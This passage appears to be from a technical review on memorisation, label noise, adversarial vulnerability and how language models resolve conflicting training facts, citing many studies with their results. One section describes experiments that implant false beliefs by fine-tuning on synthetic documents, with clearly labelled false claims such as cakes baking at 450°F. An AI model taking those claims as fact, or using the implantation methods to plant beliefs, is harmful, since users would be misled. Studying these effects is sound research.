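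The proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training, first estimates the probabilities a model would predict for each example without having trained on it. During training, it adds the logarithms of these held-out probabilities to the logits. An image of a cow on grass, which the held-out prediction already gets right, then has a low loss and little influence. An image of a cow on sand has a high loss, which pushes the model to learn something other than the background. The table compares this method with ordinary training on two image tasks and two text tasks.

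| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Memorisation-aware: average | Memorisation-aware: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

The gains are smaller on text than on images, and average accuracy falls somewhat in three of the four tasks. On the waterbird pictures, Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each training picture influenced the model's answer to that same picture. With ordinary training, this self-influence was higher for the exceptions than for the majority, as one would expect if the model had memorised the exceptions.

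Later work supports the link. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorised exceptions to particular parts of a network, and reports that disturbing those parts sharply lowers accuracy on minority groups but barely affects the majority. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses memorisation as a guide to removing spurious correlations from the dataset.

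Language data contain shortcuts too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It reports that a model that saw only the second sentence was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. A model that saw both sentences was right 89.4% of the time. Many answers can therefore be predicted from the wording of the second sentence alone, but these results don't show how much the model that saw both sentences relied on that wording.

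A model can learn a shortcut without memorising any exceptions if the training data contain none. For an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. They report that models learned to treat a mention of ambiance as a sign of a positive review, a mistake that none of the 4,038 training examples could have corrected.

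### When an exact fit does little harm on average

Large networks often fit every wrong label in their training data and still do well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting. Textbooks had long advised against fitting noisy data exactly, on the grounds that a curve through every wrong point would be useless on other inputs.

In the example of the ten bird pictures, let the shared weight be 1, so that a typical picture scores 1 and counts as a gull. The picture labelled as a tern must score −1, and the detail found only in that picture has a value of 0.1. If v is the weight on that detail, then 1 + 0.1v = −1, so v = −20. With this weight, the classifier fits all ten labels. A new picture that lacks the detail still scores 1 and counts as a gull.

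*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives a geometric example of how a model can fit a wrong label while limiting its effect on nearby predictions. Three training points form a triangle, two with the correct label 0 and one with the wrong label 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training point, so the wrong label spreads over a large part of the triangle. The paper's alternative draws a flat surface through the three labels, plotted as heights, and predicts 1 only where the surface is above one half. This region is a half-size triangle at the wrongly labelled corner, with a quarter of the original area. With d features instead of two, the fraction is 1/2^d, compared with about 1/d for the nearest-neighbour classifier. At 20 features, that is about one part in a million compared with 5%.

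Whether memorisation is harmless depends on how much the incidental details contribute to the input. Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data in three conditions. With very small incidental details, the model learned the true curve and added a narrow spike at each noisy point. With details ten times larger, it relied on them too much and only partly learned the curve. With no incidental details, it had to bend the curve to reach the noisy points, and its predictions between them varied wildly. Removing such details had helped in the cow and camel problem because a better rule could explain the exceptions, but no simple rule explains random noise.

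### Wrong answers close to ordinary inputs

A model that overfits benignly makes few errors on new inputs, but a small change to an input can still cause one. In the bird example, a new gull picture scores 1. Adding 0.06 of the odd picture's detail lowers the score to 1 − 20 × 0.06 = −0.2, so the classifier answers "tern". An input that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer is called an adversarial example.

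Belkin and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier that fits label noise exactly. Such a classifier gives wrong answers in a small region around each mislabelled training point. As the training set grows, a good interpolating classifier can make the total size of these regions negligible. But if there is some label noise everywhere, mislabelled points eventually appear in every part of the input space.

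The formal result applies to a classifier that fits every training label and whose answers approach the best possible ones as the data grow. For any distance ε, a large enough training set makes it very likely that every possible input lies within 2ε of an input the classifier gets wrong. The proof covers the input space with a finite number of balls of radius ε. With enough examples, every ball is likely to have a mislabelled training point nearby, which the classifier gets wrong because it fits the label.

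A classifier's errors can be rare and still lie close to every input. For example, suppose 1,000 mislabelled points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier is wrong on a stretch one millionth long around each. The wrong stretches cover only 0.1% of the line, so a random test would rarely find one. But every point on the line is within about 0.0005 of one, so somebody searching for a wrong answer could find it easily.

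To test this link, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, and flipped some of the labels. When the added noise was weak, the images were too alike for the network to memorise the flipped labels, so it made errors in training but few on new images or under attack. With stronger noise, the network could use the random pixels to fit every label. At one setting, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label-noise rates, while the error on attacked images rose considerably. In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images.

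The same team found that label noise in the full set of handwritten digits raised error under attack much faster than ordinary test error. They also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images to make it robust. After they randomised 15% of the labels, ordinary training fitted every example, while adversarial training left 997 unfitted, of which 994 had randomised labels. The dataset has tens of thousands of images, though, so adversarial training still fitted most of the randomised labels. On ordinary photographs, it also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled images, and it was less accurate on similar test images.

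In linear regression, a prediction is the sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so a change of size α in the input can move it by as much as α times the length of the weight vector. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, and with noise that isn't too weak, its average error goes to zero as the data grow, but its error under small deliberate changes to the input grows without limit. An exact fit to noise-free data doesn't have this problem, because its weight vector is at most as long as the true one. Penalising large weights doesn't fully solve the problem. Hao and Zhang proved that, under some further conditions, no strength of penalty makes both errors small at once.

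Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels is not enough to eliminate this sensitivity. They attribute part of what remains to the overly simple boundaries that ordinary training produces between classes.

### A bound on the harm

*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) estimates how much training data it takes before a classifier that fits noisy labels exactly must be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The paper assumes that training inputs are independent draws from some distribution and that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The classifier can be of any kind, as long as it fits every training label. Its adversarial risk is the probability that a new input lies within distance ρ of a point that the classifier gives a label that is wrong for the new input.

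Choose any bounded region C of the input space. Let μ(C) be the probability that an input falls inside it, and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the number m of training examples satisfies

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) × ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the adversarial risk is at least μ(C)/4. The proof finds balls that together hold a large part of the region's probability and shows that each is likely to contain a mislabelled example. All points in such a ball are within ρ of that example.

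If 100 balls cover all the inputs, 5% of labels are wrong, and δ is 0.01, the bound requires about 158,000 examples. With that many, any classifier that fits the data will have at least a quarter of new inputs close to one that it gets wrong. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues assumed that the inputs cluster in balls that each contain a single class, which Paleka and Sanyal consider unrealistic for ordinary image datasets.

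The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of features, so the bound is of little use for real images. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and a distance of 0.2, it would require about 10^784 examples, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000. A better proof could not remove this discrepancy without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy examples and remains almost completely robust. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend partly on how they fit wrong labels. A network that changes its answer over a wide area around each mislabelled example is much easier to mislead than one that changes it only at the example itself.

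### Human errors and random errors

Most of these results concern uniform noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform noise is almost as harmful as an attacker choosing which inputs get wrong labels. It produces at least half the adversarial risk if inputs can be perturbed twice as far and the training set is somewhat larger.

Paleka and Sanyal found that networks that fitted human labelling mistakes were less vulnerable than networks that fitted the same rate of uniform noise. This held for both of the photograph collections they used, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which people had relabelled. A majority vote of three people gave the wrong label for about 9% of pictures in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

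This is probably because people mislabel unusual pictures more often than typical ones. The mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10 had higher memorisation scores than average, which indicates that few other pictures resembled them. If a model memorises the wrong label for such a picture, its errors near that picture are far from most ordinary inputs. Experiments with uniformly flipped labels therefore probably overstate how sensitive real labelling errors make a model.

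Realistic errors can still reduce ordinary accuracy more than synthetic ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT was robust to synthetic label noise but performed substantially worse when the chance of an error depended on the example. If people make the same mistake on similar inputs, a model can learn the mistake as a shared pattern.

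In language models, a small change to the input can also bring back the right answer. Du and colleagues found that their model still computed traces of the correct sum for examples whose wrong answers it had memorised. They suggest that the correct answer emerges when the change disrupts the memorised one. A model that has memorised 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473 might therefore give 5485 when the question is written slightly differently.

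## Which side of a contradiction does a language model come to favour?

In experiments, language models often favour one of two equally common answers instead of matching their frequencies and giving each a probability of 50%. They favour answers that appeared in formal, correctly spelled text, and they learn more from sources that agreed with other documents. Correct answers can also have a modest advantage over wrong ones, mainly when the errors follow no pattern the model can learn.

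### Two biographies of one person

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a text's style affects which of two conflicting facts a model favours. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting versions of their date and place of birth, university, subject of study and employer. Five biographies in one style, such as a newspaper report, gave the first version, and five in another style, such as a novel, gave the second. For example, one newspaper-style text said Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, while a novel-style text said she was born in Paris in 1803.

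The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these biographies and then compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of the two versions. The people were invented and both versions were equally common, so neither truth nor frequency could explain a preference for either version. The table shows how often the model assigned the higher probability to the first style's version.

| Styles compared | First style's version more probable |
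|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

On average, the two formal styles did about equally well and both did better than the two informal ones, but the results varied widely between kinds of fact. The newspaper version beat the novel version on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers, and correct spelling made no clear difference for subjects of study. The scores count how often one version was more probable, not how much more probable it was, so some of these wins may be very narrow.

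When Li and colleagues rewrote the short test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. The preference therefore can't be fully explained by the original statements reading like news. The model also learned faster from formal text when there was no conflict.

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, and reached 77.3% in the version with 6.9 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B is about the same size but scored only 60.7%, so size is not the only factor. Two Chinese models, tested on Chinese text, scored 57.2% and 60.1%.

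### Agreement with other documents

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour text that has the features of documents that tend to agree with others. Newspapers and scientific reports usually agree with other documents, while novels often don't, so a model could learn to give less weight to claims written in the style of a novel.

To test this, they began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. Some people also had biographies in a neutral style, most of which supported group A's version. The others had only two biographies, one from each group. When the neutral biographies instead supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the two versions for people with only two biographies. As support for group A increased, the model's preference for group A's version increased too, even for these people. The same happened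 when the sources differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

The model's preference for newspaper style almost disappeared when the researchers made the neutral biographies support newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when the biographies supported the novels nine times out of ten. This shows that agreement with other documents can create or undo such a preference during fine-tuning. It doesn't establish that the original preference for formal text arose in the same way.

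Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a related effect without putting two sources in direct conflict. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked an alias to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which named its source. One source's statements always matched the answers, and the other's never did.

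In a second stage, the model saw new aliases from both sources but no questions about them. It was later better at answering questions about the aliases from the source that had been reliable. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs, and it first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. The training loss was nearly identical for the two sources, so it did not show that the model was learning more from one of them.

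When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on aliases from a new source than on those from the reliable one, which is harder to explain. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to learn less from the unreliable source.

A model can benefit from distinguishing true statements from false ones if true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in a one-layer network in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. For example, suppose every web page makes two claims that are either both true or both false. If each claim has only one false version and the two kinds of page are equally common, the loss on the first claim is at least 0.69 nats. But a model that can tell whether the first claim was true can predict the second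 with almost no loss.

Credible-looking sources don't always make a claim more persuasive to a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim they used 40,000 documents written by a language model and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model held the claim equally firmly whether the documents were rewritten to cite real experts and institutions, invented ones or none. It held the claim somewhat less firmly on some tests when everyday language replaced technical language.

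Removing inconsistencies from the documents and making them support the claim more directly helped much more than making them more realistic, even though some of the original documents still contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]".

These results may be compatible with those on style. In the biography experiments, the training data contained both sides, and only a feature of the source could separate them. The documents about cakes all supported one side, so choosing a side depended less on the source.

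What the model had learned before still affected how well the false claims took hold. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each of 24 false claims before fine-tuning. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests of belief. Fine-tuning worked well for a false story about a recent event, but less well for the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

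### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov tested whether a correct answer has an advantage when style and frequency are equal. He trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. He trained them from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics that could favour the correct solution.

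In one set of training data, the errors were random. For instance, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but an incorrect solution might give 2x + 11, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other set, the errors were coherent, meaning the same false rule applied to every problem of a given type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

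Krestnikov then added up the probabilities that the model gave to the correct solution and to every error the data generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. In models with 86 million parameters, about 80 times smaller than Llama-2-7B, the share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against coherent ones. It would have been 50% if the models had matched the frequencies in their training data. The second share is slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. The models therefore modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a coherent false rule.

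The smaller models scored below 50% even against random errors, and those with 3.5 million parameters scored only 18.6%. This doesn't show that they preferred the errors. In a similar test, models of that size gave errors 36% of the probability even after seeing only correct solutions, probably because they hadn't learned the arithmetic well. With a second set of data, in which each problem appeared with one solution, the preference for correct answers already appeared at 12 million parameters, so it is unclear how large a model has to be to show it.

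### Why comparing two answers can mislead

Researchers often measure a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. This can make the model appear to favour the truth when it only matches how often each answer appears in its training data.

Suppose a problem has ten equally common wrong answers, and half of the recorded solutions are correct. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. When the correct answer is compared with any one wrong answer, it has 50/(50 + 5), or 91%, of their combined probability. If half of the solutions are correct and there are N equally common wrong answers, this share is N/(N + 1), which approaches 100% as N grows. But the wrong answers together also have a probability of 50%, so the model does not favour correct answers overall.

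For the models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 77.6% when Krestnikov compared it only with the error in the training data, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of comparisons. Against all possible errors, its share was 59.0%. The two simpler measures therefore overstated the excess above 50% by a factor of three to four.

The scores for formal style don't have this problem, because each of the invented people had exactly one fact on each side.

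The division of probability among many errors still matters to users, even if it isn't a preference. At temperature zero, the model in the ten-error example would always give the correct answer. In Krestnikov's experiments, also at temperature zero, models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Some or all of this gap could arise because no single random error was more probable than the correct answer.

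### The compression explanation

Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour the answers that allow the most compact description of the data. A few correct rules can solve every problem, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is about as short as the correct one, so models should favour neither. If this explanation were right, models should give correct answers more probability as the false rule became more complicated.

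Two experiments failed to confirm this prediction. In the first, the training data contained several false rules, assigned to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the correct answer's win rate against a single error rose from 79.1% to 90.1%, but its share against all the errors fell from 47.8% to 38.7%.

The second experiment used a false rule with between 1 and 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, as the number of constants increased, the correct answer's share against a single error rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all the errors combined fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. In both experiments, the apparent gain came from the model spreading its probability over more errors.

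Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that a model's preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system. The newest version of the paper treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, no longer as a mechanism they measured. It also notes an exception to the result on coherent errors. The rule with one constant is a single false rule, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% against it, and it isn't known why this rule did worse than the others.

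### Errors that a model can predict

Another experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. The wrong answer to each multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. In one version, the last digit of one of the numbers determined the offset, so a model could learn the pattern and predict the exact error. If the offset for that digit was 7, for example, the recorded answer to 23 × 14 would be 329 instead of 322.

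Other versions set the offset by adding two or three digits, a rule that was harder to learn. A comparison version drew its errors at random from a larger set. The table gives the results for models with 474 million parameters. The first column of results compares the correct answer with the same full set of possible errors each time, and the second only with the error the training data would have used.

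| How the data chose the error | Correct answer's share against all errors | Share against the chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | – |
| From three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The second column mostly shows how well the model had learned the pattern. A model that matched frequencies but couldn't tell which of the ten offsets to expect would score about 91%. The model had learned little or nothing of the pattern with three digits, and much of it with one. As the errors became predictable, the correct answer went from an advantage of about five points to a deficit of nearly seven. The difference was similar in models with 3.08 billion parameters, where the share was 56.6% with random errors and 43.7% with errors chosen by one digit.

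At a share of 43.4%, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the predictable error. The model gave roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 23% to the predictable error and a third to the remaining errors, most of which never occurred in the data for that problem. It may have learned multiplication less well from these data, without moving towards the false system. The random and predictable versions also contained different problems, and Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities, so these explanations can't be separated.

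### Claims that a document labels as false

Text often states a claim in order to deny it, as a fact-checking article does. Mayne and colleagues (2026) reported that models came to assert a claim after being fine-tuned on documents that state it and label it as false. They call this "negation neglect".

The usual training objective may help explain the effect. Suppose a page begins with a warning that it is false and then explains that cakes bake at 450°F. Training on this page still raises the probability of "450" after words about baking cakes. The model could learn to predict "450" only after such a warning, but these pages don't train it to predict anything else when the warning is missing. Other pages that give the correct temperature could.

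Two of the experiments on sources fit this account. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, every statement from the unreliable source about an alias was false. Learning to ignore these statements would have helped the model predict the training answers. Yet it answered new questions about these aliases slightly less well than questions about aliases with no such statement. It had therefore absorbed some of the false information, even though a label marked every false statement.

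Slocum and colleagues began every false document with the same short, meaningless marker. This made the models less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the models still gave the false answer when asked about the subject without the marker. This is weaker evidence than a test of explicit denials, since the marker didn't indicate that anything was false.

The model's belief in the false claims also fell only slightly when the researchers told it, just before answering, that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should rely on common sense. It fell much more when they gave the model a detailed correct account, presented as a web search result. But a similar search result supporting the false claim also swayed the original model, so the larger drop may reflect the influence of the prompt more than a return to earlier knowledge.

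Sometimes the favoured side depended on the task. A model fine-tuned on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Fine-tuning had evidently not erased the correct law from the model.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A false answer is more likely to prevail if the wrong sources agree with one another. Suppose ten web pages give the correct height of a mountain and ten are wrong. If the wrong pages all copied the same figure, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give that figure a probability of 50%. If each page made a different mistake, each wrong figure would get only 5%. This difference would arise even if the model had no preference for or against the truth.

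Krestnikov's results suggest that models also tolerate extra errors better when they are scattered. When the training data held four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched those frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but models with 86 million parameters gave it 36%. Differences in length explained part of this excess, since the share was 31% among solutions of equal length. When the errors followed a coherent false rule instead, the smallest models preferred the false answer more often than it appeared in the data. They preferred it in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

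The result for coherent errors also held on more natural text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by always replacing a given name or other detail with the same false one. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. He couldn't reliably measure how often they preferred the original to a paragraph with random replacements, because each detail had too many possible false versions.

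Models may be less likely to favour coherent errors that conflict with other material. One variant of the mathematics experiment added checks that linked the problems to other areas of mathematics. With these checks, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer in 60.5% of comparisons, up from 51.4% without them. This fits the idea that models favour answers that agree with the rest of their data, but the experiment used only the simpler pairwise measure, which may overstate the gain.

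All of these mathematics models were small by current standards. The largest, with 3.08 billion parameters, was trained only twice for each condition, on less than half of the training data. The experiments on formal style used larger models, but fine-tuned them on invented biographies in which both sides had equal support. On the web, a false claim may be older, more common and more formally written than the correct one, and these experiments don't show how much each difference would influence a model relative to the others. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to vary a large model's original training data, which would directly test where its preference for formal text comes from.

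## Where in the network do competing answers sit?

In the models studied so far, the choice between two competing answers usually becomes visible in the last few layers. When the answers are arbitrary facts, such as two universities for one person, partly separate components seem to retrieve them. When a memorised answer breaks a rule the model has learned, the model still works out much of the rule's answer and then changes it late in the network.

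### Reading and swapping activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It represents the token as a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer changes these numbers by adding to them. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

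The logit lens applies this final step to the activations at an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a 2023 paper on an improved version, found that the original lens gave implausible predictions for some models. The original lens is also less reliable in early layers. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the lens's top token, and that information the model needs later may not appear among the top tokens.

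Activation patching tests what causes an answer. A researcher saves one component's activations from one prompt and inserts them while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes, that component can influence it. Suppose the correct answer to the original prompt has a logit of 8 on that prompt and 2 on another. If inserting one component's activations from the other prompt lowers the logit from 8 to 5, the swap causes half the drop that changing the whole prompt does, since (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5.

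### Matched models with and without a conflict

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou used both tools on their biographies of invented people. In one biography Niels Cavalli went to the University of Ukopnwm, and in another he went to the University of Ohfgrgr. The university names were random strings, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them, and the first token of each name was enough to identify it.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on two contradictory biographies for each of 1,000 people and one biography for each of another 1,000. They trained a second copy from the same starting weights, but left out one biography from each contradictory pair. Differences between the two copies are therefore good evidence of what the contradictions did.

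Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure entropy across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, in a clean copy and a conflicted one. Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. It fell together in both copies until about layer 40, then kept falling towards 0 in the clean copy but rose towards 1 in the conflicted one. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern.

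Pham and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction forms early and that the conflict appears only in the final layers. The entropy alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show which token has the highest probability. The second answer could also be present earlier in a form that the lens can't detect.

### Switching the answer

To test for causes, the researchers inserted attention activations from the clean copy, which had seen only the first answer, into the conflicted copy. They did this for the people for whom the conflicted copy gave the second biography's answer. Each model had between 486 and 503 such people out of 1,000, about half, as expected when both answers are equally common. The steering success rate is the share of these cases in which the answer switched to the first one.

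The table gives the rates for the most effective single layer and for 30 attention heads chosen separately for each question. The "real" facts come from *DYNAMICQA*, a set of questions built from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata.

| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
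| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The most effective layer was always among the last few. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, more than any of the other models, so 30 heads are a smaller share of its total. Its success rate rose when the researchers patched more heads.

The clean copy was trained on fewer biographies, which could have affected the comparison. Pham and colleagues therefore trained another clean copy, assigning the facts from the contradicting biographies to new people. Patching from this copy gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, the two models they checked.

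Silencing heads gives better evidence that the two answers have separate components. The researchers excluded any head that contributed strongly to both answers, then silenced the heads that supported only the second. For the invented people, this switched the answer to the first one in 67% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 82% to 99% in the other models. If the same heads had carried both answers, silencing them should have weakened both.

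For the real facts, this test succeeded in only 20% to 51% of cases, and fewer heads supported just one answer. The researchers created most of the contradictions by replacing the answer in a passage with a false one and training the model on both versions. The original answer may have already appeared many times in the model's earlier training data, which could make it harder to override.

### No single circuit for conflicts

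A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. A model might use the same circuit for every conflict, whatever the subject. Pham and colleagues looked for such a circuit by patching only the heads that were among the main contributors in at least half of the conflicts.

In Qwen3-4B, patching 24 shared heads switched 52% of the answers about invented people, compared with 92% for the 30 heads chosen for each question. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching 27 shared heads switched 47%, compared with 81%. The rates for real facts were lower, at 14% and 29%. GPT-2 XL had only five shared heads, and patching them had almost no effect.

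Pham and colleagues conclude that different circuits probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the one the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer. They say their search was coarse and can't rule out a shared circuit. The success of the shared heads in two models suggests that the circuits overlap somewhat. The interventions left out the blocks of neurons, which earlier research has linked to factual recall. The researchers also caution that conflicts added by further training may differ from those a model picks up from its original data.

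### Facts that change or that people dispute

*DYNAMICQA* tested whether such natural conflicts show up in a model's answers. It contains 2,500 static facts, 2,495 changing ones and 694 disputable ones. A fact counted as changing if its Wikidata entry had more than one edit. The disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes.

The researchers asked three models each question ten times, grouped the replies by meaning and calculated their semantic entropy, which measures how widely they are spread across the groups. They also gave the models passages, some with a substituted answer, and counted how often a model switched from its own answer to the one in the passage.

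| Model | Entropy: static | Entropy: changing | Entropy: disputable | Persuaded: static | Persuaded: changing | Persuaded: disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 61% | 45% | 60% |

*DYNAMICQA* concludes that models have more internal conflict about changing and disputable facts, and that these facts are harder to update through a prompt. The entropy figures provide little support for the first claim, since changing facts had lower entropy than static ones in Llama-2 and only slightly higher entropy in the other models.

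The persuasion results seem to contradict the log-odds account, in which a model with two learned answers is easier to sway. But for changing facts, software chose a similar name as the substitute answer. That name may not have been a competing answer in the training data, so the test doesn't show how easily a model would switch to one that was. For disputable facts, the passages contained the two disputed versions, and models were still somewhat harder to persuade than on static facts. However, the disputable questions came from different material, so the comparison is rough.

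Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced the main results and also found no trend towards higher entropy for changing facts. They point out that 1,369 of the 2,495 changing facts had only two edits, and that these may have been corrections or synonyms. Some questions, such as who directed a film, have answers that don't change. When Dey and colleagues applied the same persuasion test to MULAN, a dataset that selects changing facts by the kind of relation, the changing facts were the easiest to update. *DYNAMICQA* is therefore weak evidence about how much conflict real changes leave in a model.

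### Outdated office-holders

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on natural conflicts in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive, and tested four open models without training them further. In 4% to 10% of the records for which a model could produce the newer name, it favoured the former holder when the question had no date but the newer one when the question included a date.

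The researchers selected these cases because putting a date in front of the question had already produced the newer name with one wording. A different wording, also with a date in front, produced it in 61% to 81% of them. This mainly shows that the effect carries over to another wording, but it is also good evidence that the weights held both names.

Hossain and colleagues then copied the last token's activations from the dated question into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched between 72% and 85% of the answers to the newer name. That layer was the 23rd or later in models with 28 or 32 layers, which is broadly consistent with Pham and colleagues' results.

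However, late layers would do well in this test no matter where the model stored the names. The activations after the last layer already determine the next token, so copying them also copies much of the answer. How early the patch starts to work is more informative. In Mistral-7B, it was nearly as effective from layer 18 as at its peak. The other three models reached this point at layer 22 or 23.

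Another experiment shows why the layer where patching works best need not be where the preference is stored. The researchers calculated the average change a date made to the activations and added it to the activations for undated questions. Adding it at layer 2 or 3 worked at least as well as adding it at the layer where patching worked best, although patching those early layers had almost no effect. A random change of the same size also switched 18% to 31% of the answers, perhaps because the two names were often nearly tied.

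### Wrong answers built on a working rule

In the experiments with biographies and office-holders, no general rule determined the answer. But Du, Mondorf and colleagues studied a model that had learned a rule for adding four-digit numbers before it memorised the exceptions.

The researchers used the logit lens on the corrupted sums after the model had memorised their wrong answers. At layer 2 of the model's four layers, the lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of these sums and the memorised one for about 10%. By layer 3, the figures were close to 0% and 100%. The model had therefore computed many of the correct digits before replacing them. The researchers found the same sequence in a larger model that they trained from scratch on the task, using the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture.

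Only the first digit seemed to need replacing. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a corrupted sum, the model completed the correct answer almost perfectly.

Even if an intermediate result is readable, the model might not use it to produce the memorised answer. Du and colleagues tested this with a second task that required a model to combine two facts. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. If the recorded answer is wrong, the model could in principle memorise it directly from the question, without identifying Drew.

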